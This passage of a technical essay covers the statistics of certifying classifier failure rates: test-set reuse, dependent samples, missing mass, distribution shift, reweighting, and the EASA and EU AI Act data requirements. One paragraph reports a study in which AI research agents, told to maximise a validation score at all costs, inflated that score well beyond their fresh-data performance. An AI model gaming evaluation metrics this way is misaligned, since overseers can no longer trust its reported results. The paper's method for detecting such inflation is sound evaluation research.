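Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. If a result on the training data roughly matches the held-out data, the analyst receives only a confirmation. If not, Thresholdout returns an answer with added noise. It can answer a number of questions exponential in n, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gives an efficient method that works without this restriction for a large class of questions. The sample it requires grows with the square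 root of the number of questions, and the paper reports that no efficient method can do much better.

### How much reuse matters in practice

Researchers have reused the same test sets for decades with less damage than this theory allows. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions, which found little overfitting when organisers checked the entries on fresh data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that about 60% of tuning runs showed no loss from choosing settings on reused validation data.

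In reconstructing MNIST, Yadav and Bottou recovered 50,000 digits that its creators had set aside for testing but never released. LeNet-5, a classic network, misclassified 0.82% of the released test digits and 1.08% of the recovered ones, but the ranking of models stayed almost the same. They attribute this to pairing. Two models tested on the same digits are affected similarly by which digits were sampled, so the comparison between them is more accurate than either error rate.

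Reuse may not be the main cause of the higher error rate. The error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a digit using the three most similar training digits, also rose from 2.95% to 3.19%. This classifier had hardly any chance to overfit because it has so little to adjust. The familiar digits may be a little easier, perhaps because half of them come from 48 neat writers. Yadav and Bottou assume independent digits when they compute their confidence intervals, so the intervals do not account for dependence between digits from the same writer.

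Recent experiments isolate the effect of reuse better. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on image and language tasks. In each run they picked the best of 30 configurations twice, once by validation score and once by test score. Choosing on the test set inflated the reported accuracy, but in 20 of 24 combinations of model and task the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. In nearly half the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked the same configuration. Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they report it openly.

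That advice may be reasonable for ranking models, but it doesn't apply to certificates. An inflation of a quarter of a percentage point is negligible compared with an accuracy of 95%, but it is more than five times the bound of 0.046%. The experiments also relied on random search, which doesn't use information about individual mistakes. A developer who fixes robustness failures one by one learns far more about the test points.

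Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested AI agents that carry out machine learning research. With neutral instructions, agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores. With this one-bit feedback and 5,000 validation points, the guaranteed error margin was 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. When agents were given the validation data and told to maximise the score at all costs, the score was more than 10% better than on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Bertran and colleagues could detect this by giving a new agent only a brief description of the method, from which it reproduced the honest results but not the inflated ones.

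Benchmarks that report many scores may be less safe to reuse. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that the number of test points needed for valid reuse can grow exponentially with the number of criteria, but leaves open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

### The price of independent evidence

For clustered data, the developer can address the dependence directly by sampling whole clusters, picking clips at random and counting a clip as failed if any of its frames fails. This gives a valid bound on the share of clips with a failure, which also bounds the failure rate of frames if all clips are equally long. It needs far more data, since a bound of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence requires 46,050 independent clips. Adding frames from the same clips helps little. With the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu measured, doubling the variants per template from five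 to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

A long recording from one camera has no separate clips, but its frames may become nearly independent as the time between them grows. Probabilists measure the remaining dependence with a mixing coefficient β, the average total variation distance between the distribution of later frames given the earlier ones and their distribution without that knowledge. In 1994 Bin Yu used this coefficient to extend results for independent data to dependent sequences. If the developer keeps s frames with a fixed gap between them, the chance that all pass although the failure rate is at least ε is at most

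(1 − ε)^s + (s − 1)β.

Suppose the developer keeps every twentieth frame out of 10,000, and that β is 10⁻⁵ at that distance. The 500 remaining frames support a bound of 1.05% at 99% confidence. A longer gap makes β smaller but leaves fewer frames. The developer also has to justify the value of β, which the recording can't establish without further assumptions about the process.

Fresh data solves the problem of reuse. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) advises organisers of repeated competitions to keep several test sets and turn each one into a validation set after use. This lets the developer study every failure, but dividing a small dataset this way weakens the bound. If 10,000 images are split into ten sets of 1,000, with a tenth of δ for each, a model that passes on one set gets a bound of 0.69%. Running ten pass-or-fail trials on all 10,000 images instead gives a bound of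 0.069%.

### What tests of exchangeability can detect

A developer who wants to check independence from the data can test only for exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the points is equally likely. A simple test measures the average difference in robustness between consecutive images, then repeats the measurement after each of 999 random shuffles. If the images are exchangeable, the original order has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a smaller difference than every shuffle. Vovk and collaborators developed a test for data that arrive one at a time, in which a gambler bets against exchangeability at fair odds. If the data are exchangeable, the gambler has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 100.

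Such tests can detect drift, sudden changes and runs of similar points. With a suitable score, they would probably detect that students wrote the digits in the first half of the MNIST test set and employees wrote those in the second. They can't detect anything if all 10,000 points pass, because every order of the results is then the same.

Tests that rely on the order of the data miss clusters in shuffled data. Shuffling the frames of 100 clips makes the frames exchangeable, but they are still dependent. To find the clusters, the developer needs a record of which clip each frame came from, and can then compare the variation between clips with the variation after shuffling the clip labels. With 100 frames per clip, this comparison would nearly always detect a within-clip correlation of 0.01 in a graded score. However, rare failures may be more strongly correlated than the scores, and a sample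 without failures can't be used to check this.

Sometimes a single factor affects the whole dataset, such as when all the data come from one hospital or a faulty checking program reports every input as a pass. The results can then still be exchangeable, and no test on them will reveal the problem.

### Putting the doubt into the calculation

In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let an assessor be unsure whether tests are independent. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about the failure rate before testing, and updates it with the results. Salako and Zhao's prior also covers dependence between the tests.

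They use a model in which each test fails with probability x, and a failure follows another failure with probability λ. Independence means λ = x. The probability of n passes in a row is

(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n−1).

If λ is 0.99, failures come in runs of 100 on average. By the usual reasoning, 10,000 passes then give a 99% upper bound of 4.4% on the failure rate, close to the figure for 100 separate clips. If λ is 1, the first test determines all the others, so the probability of passing every test is 1 − x however many tests the assessor runs.

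The assessor states a prior for x and a probability that successive results are positively correlated, but not how strong the correlation is. Salako and Zhao then find which prior consistent with these statements gives the least confidence in the system. Their example is the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, with a target failure rate of 10⁻⁴. For one of their priors, which has an average failure rate of 10⁻⁴, the formula gives these levels of confidence that the system meets the target.

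| Tests without a failure | Independence certain | 5% chance of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 83% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 17% |

If there is any doubt about independence, confidence that the system meets its target first rises and then falls towards zero as the number of passed tests grows. A system with independent tests and a failure rate slightly below 10⁻⁴ would almost certainly fail at least once in a million tests. If the tests were perfectly correlated, all million could easily pass even with a failure rate above the target. Salako and Zhao suggest that such a record could come from tests that are too easy or from a checker that misses failures. Allowing for possible negative correlation made no visible difference.

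The confidence falls because the least favourable prior places all the doubt on λ = 1, an extreme case that an assessor who knows how the test cases were chosen may be able to rule out. The model also describes dependence only between consecutive tests, so it does not directly represent dependence among data points from the same writer or clip once their order is shuffled. Still, the method requires the assessor to assign a probability to positive correlation, which the zero-failure formula sets to zero. With the prior in the table, an assessor can reach 99% confidence only if that probability is below about 0.13%, and even then needs roughly 55,000 tests without a failure.

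## Whether the dataset covers the inputs met in use

Ten thousand independent images can leave out inputs that the system will meet. A fair sample from D misses some rare inputs by chance, and the zero-failure bound already accounts for those. But if the images come from a different distribution than the inputs in use, they may also lack inputs that are common in use, which the bound does not account for.

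### Rare inputs that a fair sample misses

Suppose that a developer sorts road images into types according to the state of the road. The missing mass is the total probability, under D, of all the types that do not appear in the dataset. Subtracting it from 1 gives the sample coverage, as *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) notes. Nobody can add up the probabilities of unseen types directly, but the types that appear exactly once give a good estimate of the total. If f₁ types appear once among n points, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is

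f₁/n.

For example, suppose a dataset has 20 images of roads: nine dry, six wet, three icy, one flooded and one covered in leaves. Two types appear only once, so the estimate is 2/20, which means that about one new image in ten should show a type missing from the first 20.

The reasoning behind this estimate starts with removing one of the 20 images at random. Its type disappears from the dataset only if no other image shares it, which is true of 2 images in 20. Under i.i.d. sampling, any image could equally well have been the last one drawn, so 2/20 estimates the chance that the next draw brings a new type. Strictly, the argument applies to a dataset of n − 1 points, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by less than 0.004 percentage points when n is 10,000. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the formula while working to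 break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

With 10,000 images, the estimate is too rough to certify a missing mass of 10⁻⁴. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on the limits of discovery by AI systems, puts the error on the order of n^(−1/2), which is about one percentage point for a dataset of this size. The estimate also depends on how the developer defines a type. It is 100% if every distinct image is its own type, because all 10,000 types then appear only once, and zero if the only types are day and night.

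Dependent data can also distort the Good–Turing estimate. If the dataset has ten frames from every scene, a type that occurs in only one scene appears ten times. No type then appears exactly once, so f₁ is zero no matter how many types are missing. *Just Wing It* (2024) studies the missing mass for sequences in which each draw depends on the one before, and cites conditions under which Good–Turing can still succeed.

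A large missing mass does not weaken the zero-failure bound. Suppose 1,000 rare types each have probability 10⁻⁶, and the network fails on all of them. A sample of 10,000 images misses about 990 of these types, so their missing mass is almost 0.1%, about twice the bound of 0.046%. But the sample should contain about ten images of the other rare types, all of which would fail. The chance of drawing no failing image is about one in 22,000. Because chance alone decides which rare types enter an i.i.d. sample, the types in the sample are evidence about the missing ones. The bound therefore already covers the missing types, and adding the missing mass to it would count their risk twice.

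Resampling a dataset provides no evidence about the types of input it lacks. Suppose that 30 types appear exactly once among 10,000 road images, so that the estimated missing mass is 0.3%. If the developer resamples the images a million times, each one appears about 100 times. No type then appears exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate falls to zero. Zero is correct for the empirical distribution, which supplied the draws, but the missing mass under D has not changed. *NOVA* draws the same distinction for generators, where the formula estimates the probability of types of output that the generator has not yet produced.

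### Collecting a test set a second time

It is hard to judge whether two datasets come from the same distribution, even when their makers follow the same instructions. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the collection of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. They took 2,000 new images from the larger collection behind CIFAR-10 and 10,000 from Flickr, a source ImageNet had used, choosing Flickr photos uploaded in a similar period. They also copied the original labelling procedures. Every model they tested did worse on the new images than on the original test sets.

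| Test set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Growth in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.8 times |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 2.3 times |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1.6 times |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 1.5 times |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 1.3 times |

Chance cannot explain drops this large, because a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 10,000 images extends at most one point in each direction. Years of tuning on the old test sets is an unlikely explanation too, since the newest models had the most opportunity to benefit from it but lost the least. On CIFAR-10, each extra point of accuracy on the original images came with about 1.7 points on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute most of the drop to a difference between the distributions. They recovered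 the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly when they kept only the easiest candidate images.

If they are right, the drops also give a lower bound on the total variation distance Λ, because the probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most Λ. ResNet-152's misclassification rate differs by about 11 percentage points between the two ImageNet test sets, so Λ between them is at least about 0.1. A developer who allowed for Λ = 0.01 would have underestimated it at least about tenfold, even though the second team was trying to copy the first.

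*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to the way Recht and colleagues selected their images. Recht and colleagues had shown each candidate to about ten paid workers and recorded its selection frequency, the share of workers who accepted its label. They then picked Flickr images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test set. But ten votes give only a rough estimate of selection frequency, and the Flickr pool contained more images with doubtful labels than ImageNet did. A Flickr image with nine votes out of ten was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same score to have a doubtful label and a high score by chance. In a simple model that Engstrom and colleagues use as an illustration, ten votes per image produce a dataset that is 71% the intended distribution and 29%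 the unfiltered pool.

Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The average was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the new images had averaged slightly higher in the first measurement. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

This largely explains why accuracy fell, but it doesn't help a developer much, because the new images were harder and a certificate from the old test set would not have covered them. The same problem arises whenever a developer removes blurred or ambiguous images from a dataset and then deploys the network where nobody removes them.

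Later research found that accuracy on shifted data often follows a straight line when plotted against accuracy on the original data, though *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that some shifts show no such trend. Where a line exists, it can predict the drop in accuracy for a new model. Recht and colleagues' line for CIFAR-10 gives accuracy on the new images as 1.69 times the original accuracy minus 72.7 points. Extrapolated to a model with a perfect score on the original test set, the line predicts an error rate of 3.7% on the new images. This suggests that a perfect test score might not rule out errors after even a barely visible change in how people collect the images.

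### Robustness on shifted images

Those experiments measured accuracy on unaltered images. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacked the shifted images as well, in about 60,700 evaluations of 706 models trained to resist attacks. It tested the CIFAR-10 models on four alternative datasets, including the one by Recht and colleagues, and on 15 artificial corruptions such as fog, blur and noise, each at five levels of severity. The perturbation radius stayed the same throughout.

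Robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classified correctly under attack, was lower on the shifted images. It fell by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models attacked in L∞ distance, 20 points for those attacked in L2 distance, and 27 points for ImageNet models. The most robust CIFAR-10 model fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, so its failure rate nearly doubled. Models that were more robust on the original images usually remained more robust on the shifted ones, but they tended to lose more points.

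Gaussian noise lowered robustness by 9 points on average, but by 46 points for the training method HAT. If a developer certifies such a network with noisy copies of images, it may be much less robust on the copies than on clean images, although the noise in Blohm and colleagues' certificates was weaker. The certificate would then understate the network's robustness and so err on the safe side.

The benchmark uses an attack to find failures, so it can miss some. Its failure rates are also thousands of times higher than those a strict certificate covers, so it doesn't show how far a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ would rise under the same shifts.

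Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained models on several kinds of image and tested them on a kind the models had never seen. Both measured and certified robustness carried over to the new kind, though this does not mean that none was lost. Li and colleagues trained each of their models on a single source, which may explain part of the disagreement. Alhamoud and colleagues also found that visual similarity between the old and new images poorly predicted how well robustness carried over, so a developer cannot defend a certificate by saying that the images in use look much like those in the dataset.

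Accuracy on clean images is also an unreliable guide to robustness when the input distribution changes. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) describes experiments that changed the distribution while preserving the meaning of the images. Models trained and tested on each altered version kept a stable accuracy on clean images, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models varied. Robustness to attacks may also not carry over to natural changes in the inputs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared models' resistance to artificial corruptions and attacks with their effective robustness, which is their accuracy on shifted images beyond what their original accuracy predicts. For natural dataset shifts, the correlations were mostly weak, ranging from −0.26 to 0.61.

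### A group that is rare in the data and common in use

A certificate can be correct for D and badly wrong in use if the failures concentrate in one group of inputs. Suppose that a group makes up 0.1% of D but 5% of the inputs in use, and that the network fails on 10% of the group and on nothing else. The group could be images from a clinic with an older scanner. The failure rate under D is

0.001 × 0.10 = 0.01%,

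while in use it is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%.

A dataset of 10,000 images contains about ten from the group, and there is a 37% chance that none of the 10,000 fails. If none fails, the developer certifies a failure rate below 0.046%. That bound is correct for D, but the failure rate in use is 0.5%, about 11 times the bound. A system that handles a million inputs a day would fail on 5,000 of them, rather than the maximum of 460 implied by the certificate.

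Collecting more images in the same way would tighten the bound, but the bound would still not apply to the failure rate in use. With 100,000 images, the developer would almost certainly see some failures, about ten on average, and would report an upper bound of roughly 0.02%, while the rate in use would still be 0.5%.

Considered separately, the group's ten passes show only that its failure rate is at most 37%, at 99% confidence. If the developer knows that the group makes up 5% of use, the bound on the failure rate in use is 5% of 37%, or 1.8%. Allowing for failures among the other inputs does not raise this bound, because the 9,990 images of those inputs would have been much more likely to reveal them.

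Images from the group are therefore far more useful than further images from D. Eleven more, for a total of 21, would bring the bound below 1% if they all passed. Getting 21 images from the group by sampling from D would take about 21,000 images. The network in the example would probably not pass, since with a failure rate of 10% there is an 89% chance that at least one of 21 images fails, and a 99% chance with 44 images.

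All this requires the developer to know that the group exists. A group that makes up 5% of use takes little data to find, since 100 randomly chosen inputs from use include at least one member with probability 99.4%. These inputs do not need class labels, but somebody has to record the scanner model or notice that the images look different. For a group that makes up 0.01% of use, a 99% chance of including a member requires about 46,000 inputs, as many as the zero-failure bound requires for a rate of 10⁻⁴.

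### Reweighting from the dataset to use

If the developer knows how often each kind of input occurs in D and in use, the test results can be reweighted. Let Q be the distribution in use, and give each input x the weight w(x) = Q(x)/D(x). The failure rate in use is then the average, under D, of the weight times the outcome, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The estimate from n data points is

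(1/n) · Σ (from i = 1 to n) w(x_i) · fail(x_i).

In the example, images from the group have weight 0.05/0.001 = 50 and all others have weight 0.95. If one image from the group fails, it counts as 50 failures, and the estimated rate in use is 50/10,000, or 0.5%. If none fails, the estimate is zero whatever the weights are. A bound is still available, because the failure rate in use is at most the largest weight times the failure rate under D:

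50 × 0.046% = 2.3%.

The table compares the bounds that a developer could report after 10,000 clean results. The true rate in use is 0.5%.

| Method | What the developer must know | Bound on the rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | That use matches D | 0.046% (false) |
| Total variation distance | That Λ is at most 0.049 | 4.9% |
| Largest weight | The group's share in D and in use | 2.3% |
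| Separate count for the group | The group's share in use and which images belong to it | 1.8% |

A common formula for the effective sample size after reweighting, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 2,900 here. That figure describes the variance when failures are spread evenly across the inputs. The worst case for the bound is that all failures lie in the group, and the 10,000 images are then equivalent to only about 200 drawn from Q. Like copying, giving ten images fifty times the weight does not provide the evidence of 500 distinct images.

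The weights can be wrong. Suppose the developer estimates the group's share from 100 inputs recorded in use and finds five. At 99% confidence, the true share could be as high as 12.6%. The separate count then supports a bound no tighter than 4.6%, and the total error probability rises to 2%. The selection of images for the second ImageNet test set was also a form of reweighting, from Flickr to ImageNet, and noise in the workers' votes distorted it. Even exact weights help only if the failure rate within each group is the same in the dataset as in use. If the "rain" group contains drizzle in the dataset but storms in use, changing its weight will not correct the result.

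Reweighting cannot correct for inputs where the dataset has no points. If the older scanner never appears in D, its weight is 0.05 divided by zero, and the weighted sum contains no term for it. A program will still return an average, but that average omits 5% of the inputs in use. The developer has to assume that all of them may fail, which gives a bound of 5.04%. More data from D cannot reduce this bound below 5%. The developer can instead collect images from the scanner, prove the network's robustness on such images by other means, or stop the system from accepting them.

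### What aviation guidance and the AI Act ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives guidance on representative data in its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (second issue, March 2024). EASA starts from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, and treats completeness and representativeness as separate properties of a dataset.

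To assess a dataset's completeness, EASA suggests dividing the input space into hypercubes according to operating parameters, such as altitude and time of day, and counting the data points in each. With four parameters and five ranges for each, there are 625 hypercubes, and 10,000 images put an average of 16 in each. Sixteen results without a failure only bound the failure rate within a hypercube at 25%. With ten parameters, there are almost ten million hypercubes, so the same 10,000 images must leave about 99.9% of them empty. According to the paper, developers need to assess completeness case by case, usually with extensive expert judgement.

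Representativeness is close to the i.i.d. assumption, in that the data should be "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". For simple quantities such as altitude or image brightness, EASA proposes standard tests of whether a sample fits a distribution, including the chi-square and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. It warns that these tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. For images, it describes a discriminator, a program that estimates whether a dataset belongs to the intended distribution. Developers must check the discriminator on data from inside and outside that distribution.

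These provisions name quantities that a developer can measure, but set no minimum number of points per hypercube, significance level or maximum distance. EASA asks the developer to fix the requirements before choosing a test, which at least prevents a choice made to suit the result. It also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", or limits on how much worse the model may perform in operation than in development, but admits that the theoretical bounds for large neural networks are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of training data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) similarly criticises the wider framework for giving only limited guidance on translating assumptions about operation into evidence about the model.

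EASA has since moved towards formal rules by publishing a proposal for detailed specifications on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal responds to the section of the EU AI Act that includes Article 10, on data.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers the data used for high-risk AI systems. In the version on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, paragraph 3 requires training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", and to have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used. Paragraph 4 requires datasets to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. Paragraph 2 requires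 developers to identify gaps in the data and how to address them. The Article does not define "sufficiently" or give a test for it, and Levy and Perl made a similar observation about the Act's robustness requirement.

Leaving out a number is defensible, because the Act covers systems as different as medical software and tools that screen job applicants, and a single threshold would be too strict for some and too lax for others. But the wording doesn't settle whether the dataset adequately covers the clinic with the older scanner. An assessor could decide that ten images take account of the setting, since the scanner is present, or that they don't, since its share of the data is fifty times too small. A requirement to report the bound for each known group, weighted by its share in use, would work with any threshold and would show that the evidence for this group is weak.

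Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. If a developer seeks out rare conditions to fill the empty hypercubes, the dataset becomes more complete but no longer follows the distribution in use, so the raw failure rate on the dataset is a biased estimate of the failure rate in use. A developer who records how each image entered the dataset can avoid this problem by calculating a failure rate for each condition and weighting it by how often that condition occurs in use.
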